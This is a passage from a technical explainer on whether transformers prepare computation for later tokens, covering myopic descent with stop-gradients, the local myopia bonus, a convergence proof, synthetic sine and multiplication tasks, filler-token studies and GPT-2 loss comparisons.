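Wu and colleagues therefore use a cheaper quantity that starts from one trained model with parameters θ*. Keep all its past hidden states as they are, and ask how much the present predictions could improve if the current computation served only the present token. The *local myopia bonus* is

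max over θ of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ)]

Estimating this quantity takes one extra training run, in which a second network learns to make the predictions while reading past states from the frozen first network. Its sign is opposite to that of the bonus in the decomposition, so a larger positive number means a larger sacrifice. The past states also differ from those in the decomposition, because they come from the trained model instead of a myopic one.

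In the two-position example, the trained model has a = 1.2. With the past held at that value, the best present setting is 0.9, which lowers the total loss from 0.90 to 0.81, a local bonus of 0.09. The first position's loss falls by 0.315, but the second's rises by 0.225 because the two positions still share the present parameters.

The local bonus is zero exactly when the model already satisfies the tied definition of myopia. So if an unrestricted optimum has a local bonus of zero, the gap must be zero. Otherwise the two can differ. In the last row of the table, the model with B has a local bonus of only 0.01 but a gap of 0.50. Swapping B for A would improve the present prediction by just 0.01, so pre-caching there barely worsens the present prediction while greatly improving later ones. A low local bonus is evidence that a model doesn't sacrifice much of its present prediction, but the model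 may still depend heavily on work done in advance.

### Properties of a task and properties of a model

The myopia gap compares two optima, so it depends on the architecture and the data together. In the two-position example, setting c to 0 prevents the second position from reading from the first, and the gap disappears. Keeping c at 1 but raising the second target from 3 to 6 quadruples the gap to 0.40.

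The same holds for transformers. In a model with a single attention layer, later positions can read only the token and position embeddings of earlier positions, so the model has very little room to prepare anything for them. If every token were independent of the ones before it, no preparation could help and the gap would be zero for any architecture. A gap measured on web text with one small model may not hold for a deeper model, or for the same model on arithmetic.

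The gap also does not determine what any particular trained model does. If A and B in the earlier example were each worth 0.50, the gap would be zero and a model with either feature would be optimal, but the local bonus would be zero for the model with A and 0.50 for the model with B.

The local bonus describes a particular model, but it can mislead if that model is poorly trained. In the two-position example, with the architecture and data unchanged, the bonus is zero at a = 1, 0.09 at a = 1.2 and about 0.56 at a = 1.5. At a = 0 it is 2.25, even though nothing in that model helps later tokens. The model is bad at its present task, so almost any retraining would improve it. If a model stopped training early, part of its local bonus may also come from poor performance on the present task.

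Even for a well-trained model, the local bonus reflects only one side of the conflict between predicting the next token and storing information for later ones. The present computation no longer has to help later tokens, but the past states it reads still had to support their own next-token predictions. Monea and colleagues hypothesise that prediction and state storage compete when they share one computation, and their model separates them. It reads each token at one position and makes its prediction at an extra position inserted after it, so the stored states can specialise too. Such a design could therefore improve on a standard model by more than that model's local bonus, even apart from the benefit of the extra computation.

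## How myopic descent blocks the gradient

Estimating the myopia gap requires a model trained without the later-token gradient. *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* (2024), a plain-language account that Wilson Wu reviewed, explains the idea as computing every term ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ separately and setting those with i < j to zero. A sequence of 64 tokens has 2,080 terms to compute, so nobody does this in practice. Myopic descent instead uses stop-gradients to prevent the terms with i < j from arising, and still needs only one backward pass per batch.

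A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged but blocks the gradient backward. In the PyTorch library, this operation is `detach`. The informal runs in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* placed stop-gradients in the attention layers. They covered four ordinary and four myopic models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with hyperparameters tuned separately for each architecture. The post gives no formula, but Wu and colleagues later published one.

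### Live keys for the present, detached keys for the past

Only attention connects positions, so only the attention layers have to change. In each of them, position j needs a key and a value for itself and for every earlier position. Its own key and value let the gradient through, but those for earlier positions are copies computed from detached hidden states, which block it.

The copies contain the same numbers as the originals, so the attention weights and predictions are the same as in an ordinary transformer, and only the backward pass differs. In the example from the first section, position 3 gave weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 to positions 1, 2 and 3. The value at position 3 still passes its 0.24 of the gradient back to the hidden state there, but the hidden states at positions 1 and 2 get none of it.

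Myopic descent must block gradients between positions in every attention layer. If one layer were left unchanged, gradients from later losses could pass through it to an earlier position's hidden state and continue down through all the layers below. Blocking them in every layer also removes the indirect routes through intermediate positions, since each of those routes includes at least one attention step.

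After training, a myopic model runs as an ordinary transformer and needs no special attention code.

### The attention formula

The gradient has to flow through a key when the query comes from the same position, but be blocked when the query comes from a later one. Standard attention has only one matrix of keys and one of values, so Wu and colleagues use two of each.

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the hidden states at each position. The live queries, keys and values are Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V, where the W's are the learned matrices of one attention head. Let K̃ and Ṽ be the keys and values to use for the past. Leaving out the constant that scales the scores, the output at position j is

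ỹⱼ = [exp(qⱼ·kⱼ) vⱼ + Σ exp(qⱼ·k̃ᵢ) ṽᵢ] / Zⱼ

where the sum runs over earlier positions i < j, and Zⱼ is the sum of all the exponentials.

To compute this for all positions at once, start as if every position used K̃ and Ṽ even for itself, and then correct the diagonal. The correct score of position j for itself is qⱼ·kⱼ, which equals qⱼ·k̃ⱼ + qⱼ·(kⱼ − k̃ⱼ). The matrix of attention weights is therefore

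A = softmax(QK̃ᵀ + diag(Q(K − K̃)ᵀ))

Here diag keeps the diagonal of a matrix and sets everything else to zero. The softmax works row by row, after the causal mask.

The output needs a similar correction. The product AṼ gives position j the sum of aⱼᵢṽᵢ over all i ≤ j. That includes aⱼⱼṽⱼ where it should have aⱼⱼvⱼ. Subtracting the wrong term and adding the right one gives

ỹⱼ = Σ aⱼᵢṽᵢ + aⱼⱼ(vⱼ − ṽⱼ), or in matrix form Ỹ = AṼ + diag(A)(V − Ṽ)

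The matrix formula in Wu and colleagues' paper has this plus sign, but the last line of their token-by-token derivation has a minus. The minus is a mistake, because it would make the position's contribution to its own output aⱼⱼ(2ṽⱼ − vⱼ).

The sign error would be easy to miss in code because vⱼ and ṽⱼ are numerically equal in myopic descent, so both signs give the same output. But with the minus sign, the gradient that reaches a position's own hidden state through its value has the wrong sign.

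### Pseudocode

For one attention head with vectors of size h:

```
def myopic_attention(X, W_Q, W_K, W_V):
    Q, K, V = X @ W_Q, X @ W_K, X @ W_V     # live
    P = detach(X)                           # same numbers, no gradient to X
    K_past, V_past = P @ W_K, P @ W_V       # W_K and W_V are still live

    scores = Q @ transpose(K_past)
    own = row_sums(Q * (K - K_past))        # zero, but carries gradient
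    scores = (scores + diagonal_matrix(own)) / sqrt(h)

    A = softmax(causal_mask(scores))
    return A @ V_past + diagonal(A) * (V - V_past)
```

In the last line, the diagonal entry for each position multiplies that position's row of V − V_past.

Three quick tests, run with dropout off, catch most mistakes. First, the output should match ordinary attention up to rounding error. Second, the loss at position j should have zero gradient with respect to the input vector at any earlier position. Third, myopic and ordinary training should give the same gradient for every parameter on a one-token sequence, which has no later positions. Only the third test catches code with the wrong sign.

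### A frozen past and an empty past

The same function works with other choices of K̃ and Ṽ, and Wu and colleagues use it for two more models.

For the local myopia bonus, the frozen, ordinarily trained model processes the text first. The new model, with the same architecture but random initial weights, then reads the frozen model's past states layer by layer. No gradient can pass between positions of the new model, because no position reads what it computed at another. Unlike myopic descent, substituting the frozen model's states changes the forward pass, so the substitution has to stay in place during evaluation.

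The paper describes the substitution slightly differently in its main text and appendix. In the main text, the past hidden states come from the frozen model, so the new model applies its own key and value matrices to them. This matches the definition of the local bonus, because Wu and colleagues count these matrices as part of the reader's computation. In the appendix, the keys and values come from the frozen model, so the new model can learn new queries but cannot change what it extracts from a past hidden state.

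Wu and colleagues suggest that a system with both models could switch to the locally myopic one for an especially important token, or near the end of a text, where there is little left to prepare for. If more text follows, the ordinary model would still have to process that position, because later positions attend to the ordinary model's states there.

The other variant sets all past keys and values to zero, again in both training and evaluation. Wu and colleagues call the result a "transformer bigram", after the classical bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. It is a baseline for how well the architecture can predict without context from earlier tokens.

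A position with a zero key still counts in the softmax, because its score is 0 and exp(0) is 1. In the earlier example, position 3 would now have scores of 0, 0 and 1. It would give itself a weight of 0.58, and the other 0.42 would go to zero vectors. Earlier positions therefore affect the output only through their number, which GPT-2's position vectors already encode.

### Where to cut

The pseudocode detaches the hidden states and then multiplies them by W_K and W_V, which are not detached. Later losses therefore still train both matrices, as Wu and colleagues' convention requires.

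Rofin and colleagues instead say that, for myopic training, it is enough to stop the gradient after the layer has computed the keys and values, except for those of the current token. In the pseudocode, K_past and V_past would become detach(K) and detach(V). Taken literally, their description means that W_K and W_V are trained only through each position's attention to itself.

The difference is easiest to see for the values. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention output. For one layer, with the same G in each case, the gradients are:

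| | Ordinary training | Past hidden states detached | Past keys and values detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the hidden states, through the values | AᵀGW_Vᵀ | diag(A)GW_Vᵀ | diag(A)GW_Vᵀ |
| To the value matrix W_V | XᵀAᵀG | XᵀAᵀG | Xᵀdiag(A)G |

Both cuts have the same effect on the hidden states, and the same pattern holds for the keys. The cuts differ only in which pairs of reader and source train the two matrices. In a 64-token sequence, all 2,080 pairs contribute to the gradient of W_V under the first cut, but only the 64 self-pairs do under the second.

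For example, a head that looks up an earlier noun needs keys that make nouns easy to find and values that carry the right information about them. Under the first cut, the loss at the reading position can train both the key and value matrices, working from a hidden state shaped by the earlier position's own loss. Under the second, that loss can train only the query matrix and the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs. The key and value matrices are trained only through each position's attention to itself, so the key matrix learns how much attention a position should pay to itself and the value matrix learns what the position gains from rereading its own state. Later positions use the resulting keys and values, even though they weren't trained for that purpose.

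Each cut removes the off-diagonal terms under one of the two conventions in the first section, so both are valid. The second follows the convention of Monea and colleagues, but it is more restrictive and could make myopia appear to hurt performance more. Myopic training does hurt performance several times as much in Rofin and colleagues' language experiment as in Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, but the models and data also differ, so the cut is only one possible reason. The two versions differ by a line or two of code, so when comparing the results, checking the released code is more reliable than going by the papers' descriptions.

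GPT-2 normalises each hidden state before attention, using learned parameters. Later losses still train those parameters if the code detaches the hidden state before normalisation, but not if it does so afterwards.

Gradients can also be blocked in other places. To trace single features, Rofin and colleagues detach one hidden state at one position and layer, which also blocks the gradient from that position's own prediction. The code repository *self reasoning tokens pytorch* explores Felipe Bonetto's proposal to stop gradients between chosen tokens. Its developer first considered a stop-gradient mask on the attention matrix, but found that this could not handle the values correctly without memory problems, and then realised that a custom backward pass could apply separate masks to queries, keys and values. For myopic descent, such a pass would replace AᵀG with diag(A)G wherever the gradient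 enters the hidden states. It would also suit fast attention kernels that never store the whole matrix A.

### When myopic descent converges

Myopic descent follows a gradient with some terms missing, so the usual guarantees for gradient descent don't apply. With θ̃ for the past and θ for the present, as in the definition of tied myopia, let

f(θ̃, θ) = Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

Ordinary training lowers f(θ, θ) and takes both arguments into account. Myopic descent differentiates with respect to the second argument only, and then uses the new value in both places:

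θ ← θ − η ∂f(θ̃, θ)/∂θ, evaluated at θ̃ = θ

where η is the step size. Each step therefore changes the past that the next step takes as given, and the total loss can go up. In the two-position example with c = 1, a myopic run that starts from the ordinary optimum at a = 1.2 drifts to a = 1, while the total loss rises from 0.90 to 1.00. (The frozen-past variant doesn't have this problem, because its past never changes.)

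Wu and colleagues prove that, for some step size, myopic descent with tied weights converges to a myopic solution if f meets three conditions:

- f is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount, and so has a single minimum.
- f is smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved.
- f is forward-biased.

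Forward bias concerns the matrix

B = ∂²f/∂θ∂θ + ∂²f/∂θ̃∂θ

at points where θ̃ = θ. The first term describes how the own-position gradient changes when the present parameters move, and the second how it changes when the past parameters move. B must be positive definite, and its condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue) must stay below some bound ρ. In other words, the past may work against the present computation's effect on this gradient, but not strongly enough to cancel or reverse it.

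The proof compares two runs that start from different points. Each step multiplies their difference by about I − ηB. If B is positive definite and η is small enough, the difference shrinks at every step, so all runs approach the same point. The own-position gradient is zero there, so by strong convexity, that point is the best setting of the present parameters when the past parameters are held fixed at the same point.

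The published proof has two problems. It sets η from the largest eigenvalue of B, which can vary from point to point, while an actual run uses one η throughout. It also assumes that B is symmetric, which a matrix of mixed second derivatives need not be. A slightly stronger condition fixes both problems, namely that a single number m > 0 satisfies vᵀBv ≥ m‖v‖² for every vector v at every point. Smoothness already limits how much B can stretch a vector to some factor M, so any η between 0 and 2m/M² works.

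With separate weights at each position, forward bias isn't necessary, because the positions converge one after another.

### An example that diverges

The two-position model shows what can go wrong without forward bias. Its predictions are a and a + ca, its targets are 0 and 3, and B is the single number 2 + c. If c = −3, the second position subtracts three times the first hidden state. Then f is still strongly convex and smooth, but B = −1.

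The own-position gradient is now

a + (a − 3a − 3) = −a − 3

The myopic gradient is zero at a = −3. This is a myopic solution because, with the past held at −3, the best present setting is also −3. But myopic descent moves away from it, because each step multiplies the distance from −3 by 1 + η, which is greater than 1 for every positive step size η. The full gradient is 5a + 6, so ordinary descent moves toward a = −1.2.

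Starting from a = 1 with a step size of 0.1, the two procedures give:

| Step | a, myopic | Total loss, myopic | a, ordinary | Total loss, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 13.0 | 1.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 17.8 | −0.10 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 24.0 | −0.65 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 3.44 | 54.8 | −1.13 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 7.37 | 184.7 | −1.20 | 0.90 |

At the start, the second prediction is −2 and its target is 3. With the past held fixed, raising a would raise this prediction. The own-position gradient reflects only that effect, so myopic descent raises a. But the first position uses the same a, and the second position subtracts three times the first position's result, so raising a by 1 lowers the second prediction by 2. The error grows, which makes the next step larger.

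A smaller step size only slows the divergence. Separate weights would prevent it.

### How far real transformers meet the conditions

No real transformer fully satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Swapping two hidden units in a feed-forward block, along with their weights, changes the parameters but not the function, so every minimum has exact copies elsewhere. A strongly convex function has only one minimum. Smoothness can also fail. The two-layer models in Wu and colleagues' synthetic experiments use the ReLU activation, whose slope jumps at zero.

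The training procedure also differs from the theorem's, which is plain gradient descent on the expected loss, run until it converges. The experiments use AdamW, an optimiser that scales the step separately for each parameter, and make a single pass through the data in batches, so a myopic model may simply need more steps. When a reviewer raised this in *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’*, one of the study's authors replied that the possible disadvantage was hard to quantify but should only hurt the myopic model. If so, training both models equally would make the measured gap too large.

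Forward bias is the condition most specific to myopic descent, and Wu and colleagues support it with an argument about the architecture rather than a measurement. The softmax adds some support because it makes attention weights sum to one, so a longer context doesn't automatically give earlier positions more influence. The learned matrices can still amplify what a position reads.

Wu and colleagues found that the own-position gradient stayed larger than the later-token gradient throughout the training of one 410-million-parameter model. This doesn't establish forward bias, because that condition depends on how the own-position gradient changes as the parameters move, not on its size. In the diverging example, forward bias fails everywhere, even at a = −1.5, where the own-position gradient is −1.5 and the later-token gradient is zero.

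The training runs are better evidence. GPT-2 trained by myopic descent from random weights reached a loss close to that of ordinary training, and it could not have done so if the run had diverged like the example.

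## Tasks that can only be solved by working in advance

GPT-2 learns ordinary text almost as well with myopic descent as with ordinary training, but myopic descent fails almost completely on some tasks. Wu and colleagues designed one such task in 2024. To do well on it, a small transformer more or less has to compute something at each position that only later positions can use.

### The sine task

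The inputs are random numbers instead of words. At each of 64 positions, the model receives a number xₙ from a standard normal distribution and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The correct output is

yₙ = xₙ if zₙ = 0

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if zₙ = 1

At position 20, for example, the answer is either x₂₀ or the sum of the sines for positions 10 to 19. Neither answer uses sin(10x₂₀), which is needed only at those positions from 21 to 30 where the switch is on. The chance that it is never needed is (1 − p)¹⁰, or about 90 percent when p is 0.01.

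Circuit sharing can't produce this feature, because the sine of the current input doesn't help the current prediction at any position. Rofin and colleagues argue that such a feature can't be learned once the gradient from later tokens is blocked, which rules out many circuits that need more than one attention layer. Their toy task with the marks after "A" is another example, and myopic models fail to learn it.

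A two-layer model could solve the sine task in two ways. In the pre-caching algorithm, the first feed-forward block computes sin(10xₙ) at every position and stores it. The second layer's attention then reads the ten most recent sines, and the model outputs their sum if the switch is on. In the brute-force algorithm, the model computes no sines until a position needs their sum. The second layer then reads the ten previous inputs and has to compute all ten sines at once.

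Attention suits the first algorithm much better because it produces weighted averages, and the average of ten sines is the required sum divided by ten. Averaging ten raw inputs destroys the information that brute force needs, because many different sets of numbers have the same average. A brute-force model would have to keep the ten inputs separate as they pass through its attention heads, then approximate ten rapidly oscillating functions with a single feed-forward block. Wu and his co-authors stress this last difficulty, citing error bounds that worsen exponentially with the number of inputs. Those bounds may be too pessimistic here, since the target is a sum of ten functions of one variable each.

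### Ordinary and myopic results

Wu and colleagues trained two models for each of four values of p, one by ordinary gradient descent and one by myopic descent. Each model had two layers, two attention heads per layer, hidden states of 128 numbers and feed-forward blocks of 512 units. They trained each model for one pass through 30 million sequences.

The loss was the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The table gives this loss divided by p, because only the positions where the switch is on are difficult. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

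| p | Chance that a sine is never needed | Ordinary training | Myopic descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Ordinary training reduced the loss by at least 92 percent compared with a model that always answers zero. Myopic descent reduced it by at most 23 percent, and not at all at p = 1, where every position requires the sum. None of the myopic runs ended with a loss above 1.26, so they did not diverge like the example in the previous section.

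More training would probably not have helped. In *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’*, one of the study's authors reported that the ordinary model's loss sat at zero for most of the run, while the myopic model's stayed at its starting value throughout. (The table does show modest progress at the three smaller values of p.)

The later-token gradient can therefore train a model to compute values it doesn't need at the current token, even when most of them are never used later. At p = 0.01, the ordinary model still computes sines in advance, although it will need only one in ten of them.

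The task is less informative about sacrifice. When the switch is off, the model only has to copy xₙ, which takes very little capacity. The ordinary model does well at both jobs, so the myopia gap here comes almost entirely from worse predictions at later positions when the gradient is blocked. We also can't learn from this task how often ordinary text requires such preparation. The data rule guarantees that the stored value never helps the present answer, whereas in ordinary text a feature that will help later, such as the topic of a paragraph, usually helps now as well.

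Wu et al. conclude that a transformer can't do well on the task without pre-caching. The experiment directly shows only that myopic descent didn't find a good solution in a model of this size. A model with many more heads and wider feed-forward blocks might solve the task by brute force, and its myopia gap would then be smaller.

### Where the sines appear

To check which algorithm the ordinary models had learned, Wu and colleagues ran them on 50,000 sequences and fitted linear probes to the hidden states. The results follow the pre-caching algorithm layer by layer:

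- Before the first layer, the state at position n correlates only with xₙ.
- After the first layer, it also correlates with sin(10xₙ), but not with the sine of any earlier input.
- After the second layer, it correlates with sin(10xₙ) and with each of the ten sines before it.

In the individual entries of the last hidden state, the ten earlier sines all appear along the same direction, as one would expect if the model stores their sum rather than ten separate values. In the myopic model, the pattern looks more like a crude version of brute force.

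A linear probe can succeed without any help from the model if the quantity it looks for is already close to a linear function of the input. That can't be the explanation here. The function sin(10x) completes a full cycle every time x moves by 0.63, so it goes up and down about six times between x = −2 and x = 2, and a straight line captures none of that. For a standard normal x, the correlation between x and sin(10x) is

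√2 · 10 · e⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹

(The formula in the paper is missing a square root, but the stated bound of 10⁻²⁰ holds either way.) The inputs are also independent of one another, so the model can't infer the sine from neighbouring positions and has to produce it through its own nonlinear computation.

The ordinary model gets the sums almost exactly right, which suggests that the second layer uses the stored sines, something probes alone wouldn't prove. It's hard to see how a network this small could be so accurate without using the sines.

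### Multiplication

Multiplication is a less artificial test. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from random weights on 10 million products, with up to eight digits in each factor. Every digit was a separate token, and numbers ran backwards from the last digit to the first. Zeros padded each factor to a fixed length and the product to twice that length. With factors padded to four digits, 62 × 31 = 1922 becomes

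2 6 0 0 * 1 3 0 0 = 2 2 9 1 0 0 0 0

The input digits are random, so multiplying them early doesn't help a model predict the next input digit, but it could help a great deal after the equals sign. For instance, the fifth digit of the product of two five-digit numbers depends on five pairs of input digits and on a carry from the digits before it. A model could start multiplying those pairs while it reads the second factor.

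The test used 1,024 new examples for each combination of lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. Both models were nearly perfect whenever at least one factor had three digits or fewer, and both failed completely on two eight-digit factors. They parted in between:

| Digits in first factor | Digits in second factor | Ordinary accuracy | Myopic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
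| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The myopic model does much better here than on the sine task. It has twelve layers at each answer digit and can reuse what it computed for earlier answer digits, which is evidently enough for short factors.

Blocking the gradient lowers accuracy by 73 percentage points when the four-digit factor comes before the eight-digit one, but by only 10 when the order is reversed. One possible reason is that a model that has already read the whole short factor can do useful computation at each of the eight digits that follow. The ordinary model is also far less accurate in the reversed order, so it may have learned less there that blocking the gradient could take away.

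A model can receive the later-token gradient and still not learn to prepare. University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication*, an account of a 2025 study, describes a two-layer model that failed completely under standard training, even though the standard objective sent gradients from the answer back to the input digits. With one added training objective, the model reached 99 percent accuracy without any supervision on written-out steps. Its attention patterns showed that it had learned to cache partial products and retrieve them later.

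### Padding with zeros

Wu and colleagues then tested whether a model could use positions that carry no information. They trained new models on factors of at most five digits, padded with zeros to either five digits or ten. The digits are written in reverse order, so the padding comes after the real digits. In the ten-digit format, the last five tokens of each factor are always zeros, and predicting them takes almost no computation. An ordinary model could learn to use the spare computation at those positions to prepare the product, but myopic training does not reward this.

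Padding improved the ordinary model, which then got 99 percent of five-digit by five-digit products right, but it reduced the myopic model's accuracy from 39 to 5 percent on those products and from 98 to 43 percent on four-digit by four-digit products.

The padding zeros seem to hurt the myopic model, since its accuracy should have stayed about the same if they were merely useless. Wu and his co-authors suggest that the longer input makes it harder for attention to find the relevant digits. The ordinary model improves on the same longer input, so its gain from the padding must outweigh any such difficulty.

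We can't tell from the accuracies what the ordinary model computes at the zeros. It may multiply digits there. The later-token gradient could also have trained it to label the real digits so that they are easier to find. That would protect it from the harm that padding does to the myopic model, but would not by itself explain the improvement.

### Filler tokens in recent language models

The padding experiment tests on a small scale whether a model can use filler tokens for computation, a question researchers have since asked about much larger models. Filler tokens have no relevant content, such as a row of dots, and sit between a question and its answer. If a model answers better with them, it may be doing useful work at positions where the next token is just another dot.

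Early results were mostly negative. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no benefit when they replaced a commercial model's written reasoning with dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers could use dots to solve two hard algorithmic tasks that they couldn't solve by answering immediately. However, learning to use the dots was difficult and needed a specific kind of supervision.

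Newer models often benefit from filler tokens without any special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by putting dots, counting sequences or the alphabet after each question and making the model answer without written reasoning. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31 to 61 percent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 percent for Kimi K2. On questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the gains were smaller, from 21 to 24 percent for DeepSeek V3 and from 27 to 36 percent for Kimi K2. Filler placed before the question did not help, which fits with causal attention, since those positions cannot attend to a question that comes after them.

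The improvement varies widely between models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 46 to 57 percent on nested arithmetic and from 72 to 82 percent on four-digit multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication but none on arithmetic. Qwen3-235B gained on neither, though every kind of filler improved its score on counting the variables in a piece of code. GPT-5.5 already scored above 98 percent on nested arithmetic and multiplication without filler.

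Model size doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested much smaller models on multiple-choice questions and found that the smaller of these tended to benefit from almost any added tokens, though too many padding tokens severely hurt most of the models.

### What the filler positions hold

Brauer and colleagues also applied the final output map to intermediate hidden states, a method called the logit lens, to see which numbers those states encode. In the atomic-number questions, the first number appears in the early filler positions and the second in later ones. Their sum appears in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answers wrongly, the two numbers are usually still present but the sum is missing.

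To test whether the answer depends on these states, the researchers copied the keys and values at the filler positions from the run for one question into the run for another. Both questions in each pair asked the model to add the same number to a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died, but the facts differed. With 100 dots, the swap moved the first question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases.

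For sums of two facts with 50 dots, swapping only the 12 positions that most clearly encoded the first number produced 93 percent of the effect of swapping all the filler. Swapping the other 41 positions had little effect.

The number 74 doesn't help predict another dot, but the final answer depends on it. So these models do work in advance in the everyday sense. This doesn't establish whether losses at later tokens trained them to do it.

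Circuit sharing is a plausible alternative. A model that can answer immediately must already have a circuit that looks up the facts and combines them in a single column of hidden states. Because every position uses the same weights, parts of that circuit may also run at each dot after the question. Brauer et al. report a result that supports this: on the systems of equations, the intermediate values appear at the filler positions across layers in the same order as when the model answers immediately. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it. However, the two atomic numbers peak at different dots, which is harder to explain if every dot runs the same circuit in the same way.

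Some of the benefit of filler tokens may come from something other than work on the question. When Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler from attending to anything before it, Qwen3-235B still improved on multiplication in prompts without worked examples, even though the filler positions had no access to the numbers. The researchers suggest that extra tokens may help by changing how attention is distributed or by shifting positions. This can't explain the swaps in DeepSeek V3, where the contents of the filler states affected the answer, but it means that a gain in accuracy alone is weak evidence of preparation.

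Baherwani and his co-authors also came close to testing the gradient path directly. They trained Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning, with a training signal only on the answer tokens. Gradients from the answer still flowed back through the hidden states at the filler positions, which received almost no other training signal. The model developed strong preferences for certain kinds of filler and got better at the tasks, but neither this training nor fine-tuning on examples gave it a lasting advantage from having filler at test time. As with the two-layer multiplication model, a gradient path from the answer to earlier positions was not enough.

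Neither of the two 2026 studies trained a model with that gradient path blocked. Wu's padding experiment did, but its model was several thousand times smaller than DeepSeek V3 and was tested on a single arithmetic task. If a myopic version of a large language model still gained from dots, that would suggest the gain comes from circuit sharing or from effects of attention and position.

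## What blocking the gradient costs on ordinary text

The sine task and multiplication are designed so that work done in advance helps. This may not be true of ordinary text, so researchers measure what a model loses without the later-token gradient by training it with and without that gradient and comparing the results. Wu and colleagues found a modest difference in 2024 with the smallest GPT-2, while Rofin and colleagues found a large one in 2026 with a much smaller model.

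### GPT-2 trained from scratch

Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from random weights on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search queries and web passages. They made a single pass through 4.6 million sequences, each cut to 64 tokens. They trained an ordinary model, a myopic model, a frozen-past model that uses the ordinary model's hidden states at earlier positions, and a transformer bigram that gets no content from earlier positions.

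| Model | Loss on held-out text (nats) | Perplexity | Difference in loss from ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 | 26.6 | |
| Myopic descent | 3.40 | 30.0 | +0.12 |
| Frozen past | 3.26 | 26.0 | −0.02 |
| Transformer bigram | 5.33 | 206 | +2.05 |

Blocking the gradient raises perplexity by about 13 percent, while removing the earlier tokens multiplies it by almost eight. Context lowers the loss by 2.05 nats under ordinary training and by 1.93 nats under myopic descent, so the myopic model keeps about 94 percent of the benefit of context. Both reductions are measured against the same bigram model, since it has no later-token gradient to block. Wu and colleagues take this as support for the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

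The 94 percent figure somewhat overstates how much the myopic model gains from earlier computation. Much of the benefit of context comes from the last few words, which a model can read directly without using anything computed at earlier positions. A better baseline would let each position read the token and position vectors of earlier positions but none of the hidden states computed there. Its loss would presumably be between 3.28 and 5.33. If it were 4.0, computation at earlier positions would lower the ordinary model's loss by 0.72 nats, and the myopic model would keep 0.60 of that, or 83 percent.

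People who train language models would not consider 0.12 nats a small difference. Among the standard transformers that Monea and colleagues trained as baselines, nearly tripling the parameters, from 131 million to 379 million, lowered the loss by 0.21 nats, from 2.858 to 2.648. Myopic descent raises the loss by more than half that amount. The comparison is rough, since those baselines trained on different text and on far more of it, but it makes "little pre-caching" a debatable description of the GPT-2 result.

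The amount of training matters too. The GPT-2 models saw about 294 million tokens, or 2.4 per parameter. A common rule of thumb for compute-efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, or about 2.5 billion here. *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* explains that the study used single passes over large datasets to keep overfitting and other small-data effects out of the comparison. That is a good reason not to repeat data, but both models probably still had a lot to learn when training stopped.

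More training might narrow the gap between the myopic and ordinary models if myopic descent is just slower. It might also widen the gap, because preparation that helps only in rare situations produces a weak training signal, and an ordinary model may need billions of tokens to learn it. The argument that equal training can only put the myopic model at a disadvantage covers only the first possibility.

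### How much the ordinary model gives up

The frozen-past model, which is trained only on the present token's loss with the past held fixed, has a loss 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's. This difference, called the local myopia bonus, shows that training for later tokens reduces the ordinary model's accuracy on the present token very little.

The estimate is imprecise because the published losses have only two decimals, so the difference could be anything from 0.01 to 0.03. The definition also requires the best possible present computation, and one training run finds only a good one, which makes the estimate too low. But from its first training step, the second network could read finished hidden states, while the ordinary model had to learn to read states that were still changing. Some of the 0.02 may come from this easier start.

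Even so, the bonus of 0.02 is much smaller than the gap of 0.12, as in the case where feature B helped later positions a lot and feature A barely helped the present one. On this evidence, preparing for later tokens worsens GPT-2's predictions only slightly, and being unable to prepare worsens them several times more.

### Losses by position

If myopic descent frees each position from computing information for later ones, the myopic model should do relatively well at the start of a sequence, where there is little earlier context to use. It should do worse later, where it depends on earlier states that weren't trained to help it. Wu and colleagues found that their myopic model does predict better than the ordinary one at the first positions, then falls behind as the context grows longer. They suggest that the effect may compound, since each position that lacks prepared information also leaves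 less for the next.

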